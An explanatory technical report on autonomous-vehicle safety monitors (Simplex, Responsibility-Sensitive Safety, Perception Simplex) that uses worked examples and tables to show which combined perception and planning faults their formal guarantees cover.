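# Which joint faults of perception and planning a safety monitor's formal guarantee covers

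## Faults, safety monitors and what a conditional guarantee says

In an autonomous vehicle, a safety monitor is a component that watches a less trusted one at run time and overrides it when the vehicle is about to break a safety condition. The less trusted component drives or flies the vehicle. It is usually a neural network, or a large body of software built around one, and nobody can prove it correct. The monitor is small enough that engineers can prove properties of it. Control engineers have worked on this arrangement for several decades, at first mostly for aircraft and later for driverless cars, under names such as runtime assurance and Simplex. Some designs come with a theorem that the vehicle stays safe even if the driving software fails. Every such theorem has conditions, and they matter most when two faults occur together, for instance when the obstacle detection and path planning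 software fail on the same stretch of road.

### The chain from sensors to brakes

Driving software usually runs as a chain. Sensors deliver camera images, radar echoes, and distances that LiDAR measures with laser pulses. Perception turns this raw data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Planning uses the list to pick a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

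*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard vocabulary for faults, errors and failures. A failure occurs when a component does not deliver correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". A fault can lie dormant until an input activates it and produces an error. The error then spreads inside the component, and when it reaches the output, it becomes an external fault for the next component. In this report, a fault is a defect or wrong output in one component that can cause an error in the components that depend on it.

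*DriveFuzz* (2022), an automated search for bugs in driving software, found faults at each stage. At the foot of a steep hill, where the road flattened out while the car still pointed down, the LiDAR and perception of the open-source system Autoware mistook the road ahead for an obstacle. Further along the chain, no component of Autoware handled collisions from the side or from behind. In a third case, a car was slipping in a puddle while its controller kept raising the torque to reach the target speed. When the car left the water, it shot forward and went out of control. A missed detection, in which perception fails to report a real obstacle, is the opposite of the first fault and more dangerous.

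Planning faults are common, at least by number of fixes. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) put 22.9% of the fixes in Autoware and a second open-source system, Apollo, under path planning and 1.4% under control. The planning share was 27.3% in Autoware and 9.2% in Apollo, which the study attributes to Autoware's larger planning module and many outside contributors. The figures therefore partly reflect where programmers work, and they are weak evidence of which faults are dangerous.

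A joint fault is a set of simultaneous faults in two or more components. If a planner brakes for a phantom obstacle, that is not a joint fault, because the planner responded correctly to wrong data and only perception is faulty. The faults may have separate causes or a common one. As an example of a common cause, Avižienis and colleagues give a burst of electromagnetic radiation that causes errors in several components at once.

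### What a monitor does

In this section, the mission layer is the capable, unverified software, and the safety layer is the simpler, verified software that can override it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the safety layer as a filter that takes the vehicle's current state and the mission layer's proposed command, and passes the command through unchanged unless safety requires a different one. A person can also take the place of the mission layer's software. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

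A monitor has to act while the car can still avoid the violation. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. With distance *d* to the wall, speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a*, the car can still stop if *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*. The monitor must keep the car inside this subset of the collision-free states. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which reviews such systems, notes that the monitor must also allow for delays in sensing, computing and actuation. At 20 m/s with a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop, and a half-second delay adds another 10 m.

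The fallback is the action that the monitor takes. For a ground vehicle this is typically braking to a stop, because a vehicle at rest in a safe place stays there. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so its fallback may be a circle that it can fly safely for as long as needed. Neither fallback is safe in every sense. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) warns that emergency braking may be dangerous on a highway, and that handing control back to a human driver is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction. A theorem that a car never hits the obstacle in front may be correct and still not cover a collision with a lorry behind.

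### Why the small part is easier to verify

Verifying a component means proving that it meets a stated requirement. A monitor's requirement covers only safety, while the mission layer handles comfort, speed and navigation. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the proof therefore gets no harder as the mission layer grows, and that engineers need not repeat it after each software update. The stopping rule above is one inequality. If the monitor enforces it correctly, the inequality holds whatever command arrives, so the proof does not depend on where the command came from.

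Proving something about a neural network directly is harder. Researchers who build tools for this hold a yearly competition. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its input, a condition on its output and a time limit, and the tool must prove that every input meeting the first condition gives an output meeting the second, or find a counterexample. The 2026 round had 3,618 problems on 553 networks, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification "an open problem". The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so size alone no longer rules out attempting a proof. But according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the tools have to prove only that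 small changes to a given image, from a single pixel up to all 150,528, cannot change its label, so a successful proof covers only that image and slight variations of it.

The tools are improving fast. A verifier that two researchers produced in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, took second place in 2026. This progress does not help with the other difficulty, which is that nobody can write down the property worth proving. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) lists the missing specification among the main reasons why methods that work for ordinary software are hard to apply to learned components. Proving that "the network reports every pedestrian", for example, would require a formula for which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian. A monitor avoids this problem because its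 own requirement is expressed in metres and metres per second.

In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, engineers turn the requirement that a mobile robot must not collide with a human into a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser senses. The rule is easy to check and prove, but it depends on the laser sensing obstacles correctly. The survey notes that traditional monitors are often designed on the assumption that perception is reliable.

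### The guarantee as an if-then statement

Each of the four stages of the chain can be healthy or faulty, which gives 16 combinations: one with no fault, four with a single fault and eleven with joint faults. The fault space is the set of all combinations of component faults, with their sizes where size matters. It often does. For example, distance errors of half a metre and four metres are the same kind of fault but have very different effects.

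A monitor's guarantee then has this form: *for every run whose faults lie in set F and whose conditions meet C, the system stays safe.* F is a region of the fault space, and C lists operating conditions such as a top speed or a dry road. Together they make up the guarantee envelope. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses this term and shows its own envelope as a diagram of fault regions. The paper's monitor for cars, like nearly any such monitor, relies on working brakes, so its guarantee doesn't cover a run with failed brakes. The brakes belong to the trusted base, the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

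An if-then statement is true whenever its if-part is false. Suppose the brakes fail, which is outside F. The theorem is true whether the car hits a wall or rolls to a halt on an uphill slope, so it gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other. It implies neither safety nor danger for any run that is outside F or breaks C.

The proof cannot establish whether a real vehicle stays inside the envelope. Hobbs and colleagues say that when a system departs significantly from its mathematical model, guarantees derived from the model are invalid. Avižienis and colleagues name two ways in which assumptions about faults can be wrong. A failed component may behave differently from what its designers assumed, or components that were assumed to fail independently may fail from a common cause.

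### A vehicle and a wall

Suppose a vehicle must stay at least 5 m from a wall and is moving towards it so slowly that its stopping distance is negligible. The planner and the monitor both use distance readings from a single sensor. A fault-free planner stops the vehicle when the sensor reads 10 m. If the vehicle is still moving when the sensor reads 7 m, the monitor stops it. The designers chose 7 m to allow for the sensor overestimating the distance by up to 2 m. With the largest such error, the vehicle would stop 5 m from the wall.

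The planner now fails by never commanding a stop, and the sensor overestimates the distance by 4 m. The table gives the true distance at which the vehicle comes to rest.

| | Healthy planner | Planner never stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct distance | 10 m | 7 m |
| Distance overestimated by 4 m | 6 m | 3 m (violation) |

Let *e* be the overestimate and *p* the measured distance at which the planner stops (zero if it never does). The vehicle then stops max(*p*, 7) − *e* metres from the wall. Because max(*p*, 7) is at least 7 for any planner, an overestimate of at most 2 m leaves at least 5 m, which proves the monitor's theorem. F therefore contains every planner fault combined with every overestimate up to 2 m, and C contains the low speed, the working brakes and a start far enough from the wall. The top row of the table is inside the envelope and the bottom row is outside it.

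Each fault alone is harmless here because the other component is healthy, but the two together break the safety condition. A healthy planner stops 5 m earlier than it has to, and this slack absorbs the 4 m of measurement error. When the planner fails, that slack disappears, leaving only the monitor's own 2 m margin, which is too small to absorb the error.

One can also prove a second theorem, that the vehicle is safe with a healthy planner and an overestimate of up to 5 m. Together the two theorems cover the sensor fault alone and the planner fault alone, but not both faults at once. The joint fault is a third point in the fault space, and its safety does not follow from safety at the other two. Covering it requires a theorem whose F contains the combination, and nobody can prove one in this case because the vehicle stops at 3 m with both faults.

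Whether the guarantee covers a joint fault of perception and planning depends on how large the faults are. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 1 m and the planner never stops the vehicle, the vehicle still comes to rest at 6 m, and the monitor's theorem covers the case. A violation can occur even when the planner has not failed completely. A planner that stops late, at a measured 8 m, leaves only 4 m if the sensor overestimates by 4 m.

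In the bottom left cell, the vehicle stops with a metre to spare even though the 4 m error exceeds the 2 m allowance and so falls outside the monitor's envelope. The monitor does nothing in this run, because the healthy planner has already stopped the vehicle at a measured 10 m. A tester who saw only this run might wrongly conclude that the monitor can handle errors of 4 m.

### Deterministic, probabilistic and measured

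The wall theorem is a deterministic guarantee that holds without exception within the envelope. Bensalem and colleagues consider such guarantees infeasible in practice for systems with learned components, because the environment is too uncertain, and they prefer to measure safety in probabilities. Their disagreement with the designers of monitors is smaller than it sounds, because a monitor's theorem applies only when its conditions hold. The uncertainty is then about whether those conditions hold, and how often they do has yet to be determined.

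If violations never occur inside the envelope, the probability of a violation equals the probability of leaving the envelope times the probability of a violation once outside, so it cannot exceed the probability of leaving. Suppose the sensor overestimates by more than 2 m in one approach out of 10,000 and the conditions in C always hold. Then at most one approach in 10,000 ends too close to the wall. The true figure may be far lower, because a healthy planner handles errors up to 5 m. But Hobbs and colleagues report that commercial aviation sets its threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure at about one in a billion flight hours. Meeting a target like that by this bound alone would require departures from the envelope to be just as rare.

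A probabilistic guarantee bounds the probability of a violation, given assumptions about how likely each fault is. The probabilities of two faults can be multiplied only if the faults are independent. In that case, a planner that fails once in 1,000 runs and a sensor that fails once in 10,000 would fail together once in ten million. Bensalem and colleagues make the related point that an overall error rate for perception is enough only if perception failures are uncorrelated with those of other components. Otherwise, the analysis has to consider the error on each input.

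They also distinguish a weaker, statistical guarantee, which uses samples to bound the error rate below some small number with high confidence. For example, 3,000 independent runs without a failure support a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, provided future runs come from the same mix of situations.

Measured performance records what happened in tests. Testers often use fault injection, deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds, and they may report coverage, the share of hazardous situations that the monitor resolved. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, tested its monitor under varied traffic densities, route layouts and fault start times. Missions consistently succeeded more often with the monitor than with the faulty planner alone. The tests also counted fallbacks, a drawback of monitoring that safety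 theorems usually leave out. One simpler monitor, which checked only the current state of the mission, triggered about 30 fallbacks on average, while another, which looked ahead but considered only immediate driving safety, triggered fewer than 3.

Testers can examine joint faults that no theorem covers, but their results apply only to the faults they chose and the setting in which they ran the tests. Ferreira and colleagues cite an experiment by Haq and colleagues in which simulated driving exposed several safety violations that tests of the network on its own had missed.

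## Monitors that check the planner: Simplex controllers and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use an unverified controller by pairing it with a simple, verified one. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s, and many later monitors are variants of it. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting problem in which programmers can prove a slow sorting program correct but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, without adding, changing or deleting items, and then check that the result is in order. If it is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a person did the sorting in its place.

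Steering commands are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether one is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the backup controller could still save the vehicle after the command. If it might not, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise the monitor accepts it, without knowing whether it is correct. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a new and complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. While the normal controller flies, the aircraft should stay within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise.

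### The recoverable set and the switching rule

Like the stopping rule, Simplex has to act before the vehicle reaches its limits. Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, describe how engineers work out when it must act. The engineers first list the limits the vehicle must respect, such as a maximum engine speed. Within those limits, they look for a recoverable set, a set of states in which the backup controller can keep the vehicle indefinitely.

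One way to find such a set uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that the backup controller always drives down. The states where this function is below a given level form an ellipsoid, which the vehicle cannot leave while the backup is in control. Software searches for the largest ellipsoid that fits within the limits. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues use a related proof for systems that switch between several modes of behaviour.

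At each run-time check, the monitor reads the current state, uses a mathematical model of the vehicle to predict the state at the next check, and tests whether the predicted state lies in the recoverable set. If it does, the command goes to the actuators for the steering, throttle and brakes. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from a stationary obstacle, with brakes that deliver 8 m/s². It needs 25 m to stop, so its state is recoverable. The neural network in control now commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², and the next check is half a second away. By then the car would be travelling at 21.5 m/s with 19.6 m left, and it would need 28.9 m to stop. The monitor therefore rejects the command and brakes at once, and the car stops 5 m short of the obstacle.

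The safety proof is an induction over these checks. If the state is recoverable at one check, it is also recoverable at the next. When the monitor passes a command, it has already tested that the next state is recoverable, and when it rejects one, the backup keeps the state recoverable. The proof again doesn't depend on where the command came from, so the set F of covered faults contains every possible fault of the controller.

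The induction still depends on the measured state, the vehicle model and the actuators. If one of them is wrong, the vehicle may not end up where the monitor predicted. Sha also requires that faults in the complex part of the software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part runs on time.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design may not work if a physical failure changes how the vehicle moves. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) built a Simplex-like monitor for a simulated racing car driven by a neural network. Its long-term guarantee holds only as long as the car moves as the verified model allows. They found that disturbances missing from the model made it difficult for a car to satisfy the monitor all the time, so their version tolerates lapses as long as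 a separate short-term prediction shows no collision. An earlier monitor from the same line of work checked at run time whether the model still fit the observed motion.

The measured state is the hardest of the three to secure on a road. For an aircraft in empty sky, it consists of quantities such as speed, altitude and bank angle, which instruments measure directly. A car's state also includes the position and speed of everything nearby, which the monitor gets from perception. In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) say that Simplex, whose designers have to work out the safe set in advance, makes a "closed world assumption". They relax this assumption in their own design for driverless cars.

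### The RSS following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules precise enough for mathematical proof. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident, but it cannot prevent every accident, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it. A planner can follow the rules itself, or a monitor can enforce them on an untrusted planner. In the second case RSS works much like Simplex, with safe distances as the recoverable set and braking as the backup.

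The simplest rule concerns a car that follows another in the same lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car then brakes too, though less hard. The minimum safe gap *D* is

*D* = max(0, *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*))

where

- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* the speed of the front car,
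- *ρ* is the response time of the rear car,
- *a* is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time,
- *b* is the least deceleration with which the rear car then brakes,
- *B* is the greatest deceleration that the rear car expects of the front car.

The first three terms after the zero add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car covers. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 6 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 36.75 m to stop, for a total of 47 m. The front car stops within 25 m, so the minimum gap is 22 m.

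The proof resembles the one for Simplex. The gap must shrink to the minimum before the cars can collide, and at the minimum the rear car still has just enough room to respond. The planner may do anything while the gap is safe, and it may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, after which the car must brake. The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than *B*. Designers could set *B* to infinity, but then the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. In this example it would keep 47 m away instead of 22 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say such a setting rules out a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values.

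### The same check with faulty perception

If the planner now fails by following too closely, the true gap is 17 m, with both cars still driving at 20 m/s. The monitor intervenes when perception is correct, but any of three perception faults prevents it from doing so.

| Perception output | Gap in the check | Minimum gap | Monitor's action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 17 m | 22 m | Brakes |
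| Gap overestimated by 8 m | 25 m | 22 m | None |
| Front car's speed overestimated by 5 m/s | 17 m | 8 m | None |
| Front car missing | No value | No value | None |

In the lower three rows, the monitor works correctly but on wrong data, so its output is the same as on a safe road and it raises no alarm.

Suppose the gap is overestimated by 8 m and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². As the front car slows, the minimum gap grows, and the monitor reacts after 0.15 seconds, which is too late. Even if the rear car holds its speed during the half-second response time and then brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the front car at about 7 m/s.

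A planner without a fault would have prevented this. If it kept a two-second gap, it would follow at a measured 40 m, and the true distance of 32 m would still be well above the minimum. As with the vehicle and the wall, the extra distance the planner keeps makes up for the measurement error unless a planner fault removes it.

A car missing from the object list is worse, because the monitor adds no protection against this fault, whether or not the planner has also failed. RSS calculates a minimum gap between pairs of cars, so without the front car there is no gap to enforce. If the missing car is stationary, even a planner that works correctly treats the road as empty, and the automated car can hit the stationary one at 20 m/s.

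A small position error can have the same effect as a missed detection. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car at 30 m/s with a stationary vehicle 150 m ahead. If the vehicle is in the same lane and there is no time to change lanes, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² immediately. If the vehicle is at the roadside, the car does not need to brake hard. The two positions may be only 5 m apart, so an error of less than 3.5% of the distance is enough to confuse them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways errors relative to the lane instead of the car.

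### How the RSS authors treat sensing errors

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a car with a provably safe driving policy can still cause an accident through a hardware failure, a software bug or a sensing mistake. They define a "safety-critic miss" as a dangerous situation that the sensing system classifies as safe. The opposite mistake, a "safety-critic ghost", can also be dangerous, because the car may brake hard for no reason when another car is close behind. They aim for a one-in-a-billion probability per hour of an accident from any of these causes.

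The collision proof does not help to reach this goal, since it takes the sensed situation as given. The paper proposes three sensing subsystems that use different technologies, and treats a situation as safe only if at least two of them agree that it is. Its estimate multiplies the subsystems' failure rates, which is valid only if their errors are nearly independent. The overall safety argument therefore combines a deterministic theorem with a probabilistic estimate, and it is only as strong as the weaker of the two.

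They worry less about wrong measurements than about missed objects. They argue that the planner's preference for a comfortable ride usually keeps the car far from the minimum distance, so reasonable measurement errors are unlikely to matter. This is plausible when the planner works correctly, but a monitor is there to guard against a faulty planner, which may not keep a comfortable distance. The proof does cover a faulty planner, but it assumes correct measurements, so neither the argument nor the proof covers a faulty planner combined with measurement errors.

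### Adding a perception monitor

Perception can be monitored as well. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, Intel Labs, 2021) presents a perception monitor that can run alongside an RSS planning monitor. It checks the list of objects that perception produces in two ways. A sensor check divides the surroundings into a grid and marks the cells in which LiDAR detects an obstacle. If an occupied cell does not belong to any object on the list, perception has probably missed something or put it in the wrong place. A plausibility check compares each object's successive positions and speeds with limits on how fast real objects can accelerate and turn.

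The researchers tested the monitor in the driving simulator CARLA by altering positions and speeds in the simulator's true object list and counting how many of the errors the monitor caught. With half-metre grid cells, it caught more than 90% of lasting position errors of at least 0.7 m. In some tests, occlusion limited the result because the LiDAR could not see every object on the true list. Speed errors were harder to catch. The monitor reliably caught brief ones above 2 m/s, but lasting ones only above 6 m/s. According to the researchers, speed errors typically become critical for safety at about 3 m/s.

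In the RSS example, perception overestimated the front car's speed by 5 m/s. That error is below the 6 m/s threshold, so the perception monitor may not raise an alarm even if the error lasts. The planning monitor then accepts a gap of 8 m when 22 m is necessary, and a faulty planner can reduce the gap to 8 m. The joint fault can therefore go undetected even though both monitors are working as designed.

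The two monitors can be combined. Suppose the perception monitor guaranteed that undetected errors never exceed 0.7 m in position and 6 m/s in speed. The planning monitor could then assume the worst case within those bounds. If the front car's reported speed were 20 m/s, the planning monitor would use 14 m/s and subtract 0.7 m from the measured gap. The minimum gap would rise from 22 m to about 35.5 m, and the theorem would cover any planner fault together with any undetected perception error. However, the car would have to keep a much longer following distance on every trip, even though the great majority of trips have no fault.

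Buerkle and colleagues do not offer a formal guarantee. Their thresholds come from tests, and a detection rate above 90% still leaves some errors that nobody has bounded. Perception Simplex does offer a guarantee, but only against missed obstacles.

The paper also leaves the response to a detected error up to the planning monitor, which might, for example, make worst-case assumptions about the doubtful values. For a joint fault, the alarm has to come before the faulty planner has used up the stopping distance. If the true gap has shrunk to 17 m when the alarm sounds, the car is 5 m short of the minimum and even a correct response may fail.

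Finally, both monitors may depend on the same hardware. If the main perception software and the perception monitor share a LiDAR that stops detecting dark objects, the object list and the grid will both show a clear road. Törngren and colleagues make it a design principle that the main channel and its supervisor should avoid common causes of failure. They also warn that an undetected error puts the car in a hazardous state with unknown consequences.

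### A verified stop that shares a sensor

A verified monitor can leave much of a system outside its proof. For example, *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) added a safety system to a small four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Unverified navigation software, built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), drives the robot. The safety system enforces only one rule, that the robot must stop when an obstacle comes within 5 cm.

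The researchers verified two parts. The first was the small decision-making program at the centre of the safety system. They used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, to show that whenever this program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. With a second tool, they verified a model of the relay between the navigation software and the wheels, showing that once the safety system has requested a stop, the relay replaces every speed command with zero. This second result covers any navigation fault, much as Simplex covers any controller fault.

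The proof guarantees that the robot eventually stops, but it sets no limit on how long that takes, because the model checker cannot express deadlines. At half a metre per second, a robot travels 5 cm for every tenth of a second of delay. In laboratory tests, the robot stopped every time, both for obstacles missing from its map and for obstacles moved while it was driving. That is good evidence for the tested situations, but the proof does not account for it.

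The proof also applies only after the program has registered the obstacle. On the real robot, this depends on a LiDAR scan that the navigation software also uses. If the scan shows too much free space, the navigation software may steer towards the obstacle while the safety system fails to stop the robot. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their verification leaves out perception errors, message delays and actuator uncertainty, and that the guarantee therefore applies mainly to the program's internal decisions. The two systems shared a sensor and a computer because resources were limited, and the team aims to separate them. A second LiDAR would remove one common cause of failure, but the proof would still depend on that LiDAR's readings.

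### One property at a time

Even with perfect perception, a monitor covers only planner faults that violate the property it checks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tested what happens when a planner fault breaks a different requirement. In a highway simulator, a car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted regions and reach its goal within a fuel budget. The researchers corrupted the planner's high-level commands so that the car skipped a checkpoint, headed into a restricted region or wasted too much of its fuel budget, all of which can happen without a collision.

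They ran the faulty planner alone and with each of five monitors, 108 times per setup, with the same traffic and faults. Three of the monitors checked only driving safety: a Simplex monitor, a collision-avoidance method called ORCA, and a monitor that predicted driving hazards. The other two also checked the mission, one by looking at its current state and the other by predicting whether the car could still complete it.

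| Setup | Missions completed | Mission faults detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty planner alone | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex | 44% | 0% |
| ORCA | 40% | 0% |
| Prediction of driving hazards | 48% | 0% |
| Current state of the mission | 44% | 41% |
| Prediction of the mission | 73% | 59% |

The uncertainty is about nine percentage points either way, so the small differences among the first five rows mean little. The three driving-safety monitors responded to collision risks but detected no mission faults, because their rules did not cover checkpoints, regions or budgets. The monitor of the mission's current state detected 41% of the faults but rescued no more missions than the planner did alone, because it often intervened after the mission was in trouble.

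A smaller test with a learned planner gave a similar result. Over 36 runs per setup, the planner completed 28% of its missions without a monitor, 25% with a Simplex monitor and 75% with the monitor that predicted the mission.

The best monitor still failed in about a quarter of the runs in the main test. Late or absent detection contributed to only nine of the 30 failures analysed. The fallback, which slowed the car and kept it in its lane, started in all 30 but did not prevent the failure. Detecting a fault helps only if the fallback can still correct its effects, and in dense traffic it often could not.

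A designer can add one monitor for each property, but the monitors' fallbacks may conflict. In *SOTER on ROS* (2020), a framework for building robots from Simplex modules, a delivery robot has three monitors. One sends it to a charging station when the battery is low, one keeps it inside a permitted area, and one makes it wait when another robot is heading for the same spot. If several monitors report danger at once, the robot follows a fixed priority order, with collisions first and the battery last, so a robot with a nearly empty battery may have to wait for another robot before going to its charger. The battery guarantee assumes that the battery fallback is running, so it does not hold while another monitor has control.

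## Perception Simplex: a guarantee against missed obstacles

An RSS monitor does not react to a car that perception leaves off the object list. Perception Simplex targets this fault by adding a second obstacle detector, which uses geometry instead of a neural network. The system brakes if the neural detector has missed an obstacle the vehicle might hit. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the design, and *Perception simplex* (2024) is the group's revised journal version. The group includes Sha, who developed the original Simplex.

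The group chose missed obstacles because they had contributed to real crashes. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes involving automated driving that had investigation reports, including the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. In each, the software had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it. The obstacles were two lorries, a pedestrian and a highway crash cushion.

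### The second detector

Avoiding a collision takes much less information than driving does. The detector has to measure how far away an obstacle is and which stretch of road it blocks, but it doesn't have to classify the obstacle or determine whether it is one object or two. If the detector underestimates the distance, the car only brakes early. Overestimates are dangerous and need a strict limit.

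An older algorithm called Depth Clustering can do this smaller task. Its first step separates obstacles from the road. A rotating LiDAR has a vertical stack of lasers, so it produces a column of points in each direction. The algorithm treats the lowest point as road and works upwards, computing the slope of the line from each point to the next. The slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on the vertical back of a car. Where the slope changes by more than a threshold (10° in the group's tests), the algorithm marks the upper point and everything above it in the column as an obstacle.

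Bansal and colleagues proved when this works. They start with a vertical obstacle on flat ground and assume exact measurements. In this case, the algorithm always finds the obstacle if two neighbouring beams hit it. The slope is zero on the road, somewhere between zero and 90° from the last road point to the first obstacle point, and 90° between the two obstacle points. The two changes in slope add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, far above the threshold.

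If only one beam hits the obstacle, whether the algorithm detects it depends on the slope from the last road point to the point where the beam hits. Suppose the beam hits 0.4 m above the ground. If the last road point is 2 m in front of the obstacle, the slope is about 11°, and the algorithm detects the obstacle. If the last road point is 3 m in front, the slope is less than 8°, and the algorithm classifies the obstacle as road.

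Distance matters because the beams fan out. With one degree between neighbouring beams, the gap between them is 17 cm at 10 m and 87 cm at 50 m, so a low obstacle that several beams hit at close range may catch one or none further away. The exact minimum height goes up and down with distance, depending on where the beams happen to fall. To get a usable rule, the researchers drew a straight line that is never below the exact values. This is the detectability model. The algorithm always finds an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

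*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. For the LiDAR in the group's first simulations, the rule is *y* ≥ 0.037*x* − 0.034. The algorithm may also find obstacles that break the rule, but nothing guarantees it.

Further theorems extend the result to sloping surfaces, obstacles that start above the ground, changes in the slope of the road and small measurement errors. The algorithm cannot detect a surface that slopes less than the threshold, such as a shallow ramp, at any distance. According to *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), which adapts the method to air taxis, the limits for ground vehicles hold for obstacles with flat surfaces, such as boxes.

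The model also needs three conditions:

- Every beam that hits something solid within range must return a measurable echo from the first thing it hits. Fog, rain, smoke and dust can break this condition, and so can extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for the beams to hit it. For the roof LiDAR of the driverless-taxi company Waymo, this means just under 18 cm at 75 m.
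- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. The lowest beam of the Waymo LiDAR reaches the road 6.7 m away, so closer obstacles need another sensor.

### The monitor's decision, step by step

The monitor compares the two detectors and acts on some of their disagreements. The procedure that Bansal and colleagues describe has six steps.

1. The monitor limits the car's speed so that the car can stop within the distance at which detection is certain. In poor visibility it lowers the limit. If the air is too thick for any useful speed and no obstacle has gone missing, it directs the driving software to find a safe place to stop.
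2. The geometric detector searches the latest LiDAR scan for obstacles.
3. For each obstacle it finds, the monitor looks for a match on the neural detector's list. The match must be close enough in distance and cover enough of the obstacle's width. If there is one, the monitor takes no action on that obstacle.
4. If there is no match, the monitor tests whether the car could hit the obstacle before it can stop. If it could not, the monitor only informs the driving software of the miss.
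5. If the car could hit the obstacle, the monitor overrides the driving software and applies the emergency brake.
6. Once the neural detector reports the obstacle, the monitor releases the brake and returns control.

The revised version also limits the effect of false detections that last only a moment.

Step 3 also catches some distance errors. The group's test on recorded traffic allowed an overestimate of at most 10 cm plus 5% of the true distance. With that tolerance, a neural detector that places a stopped car at 25 m when it is 17 m away counts as having missed the car. The monitor does not compare speeds, so it does not catch errors in speed.

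### The safe speed

The speed limit in step 1 follows from the detectability model. Let *D* be the distance at which detection is certain, minus a safety margin, *v* the speed, *L* the delay between a scan and the start of braking, and *a* the deceleration. At the highest safe speed, the delay and the braking together use up the whole distance:

*D* = *vL* + *v*²/(2*a*)

This is a quadratic equation in *v*, and its positive solution is

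*v* = −*aL* + √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*)

For the simulated car, Bansal and colleagues used *a* = 7.5 m/s² and *L* = 0.01 s. The lowest obstacle the car had to detect was the back of a sedan, which they took to be 0.75 m high. The detectability model guarantees detection up to (0.75 + 0.034)/0.037 = 21.2 m. Subtracting a margin of 0.1 m leaves *D* = 21.1 m, which gives a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h.

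The LiDAR's range of 100 m is the greatest distance at which a beam can still produce an echo. That would be enough for a speed of 38.6 m/s, but at 100 m the beams are so far apart that the model guarantees detection only for obstacles at least 3.67 m tall. The table shows the same formula applied to other heights.

| Lowest obstacle to detect | Detection certain up to | Safe speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
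| 0.25 m | 7.7 m | 10.6 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 21.2 m | 17.7 m/s |
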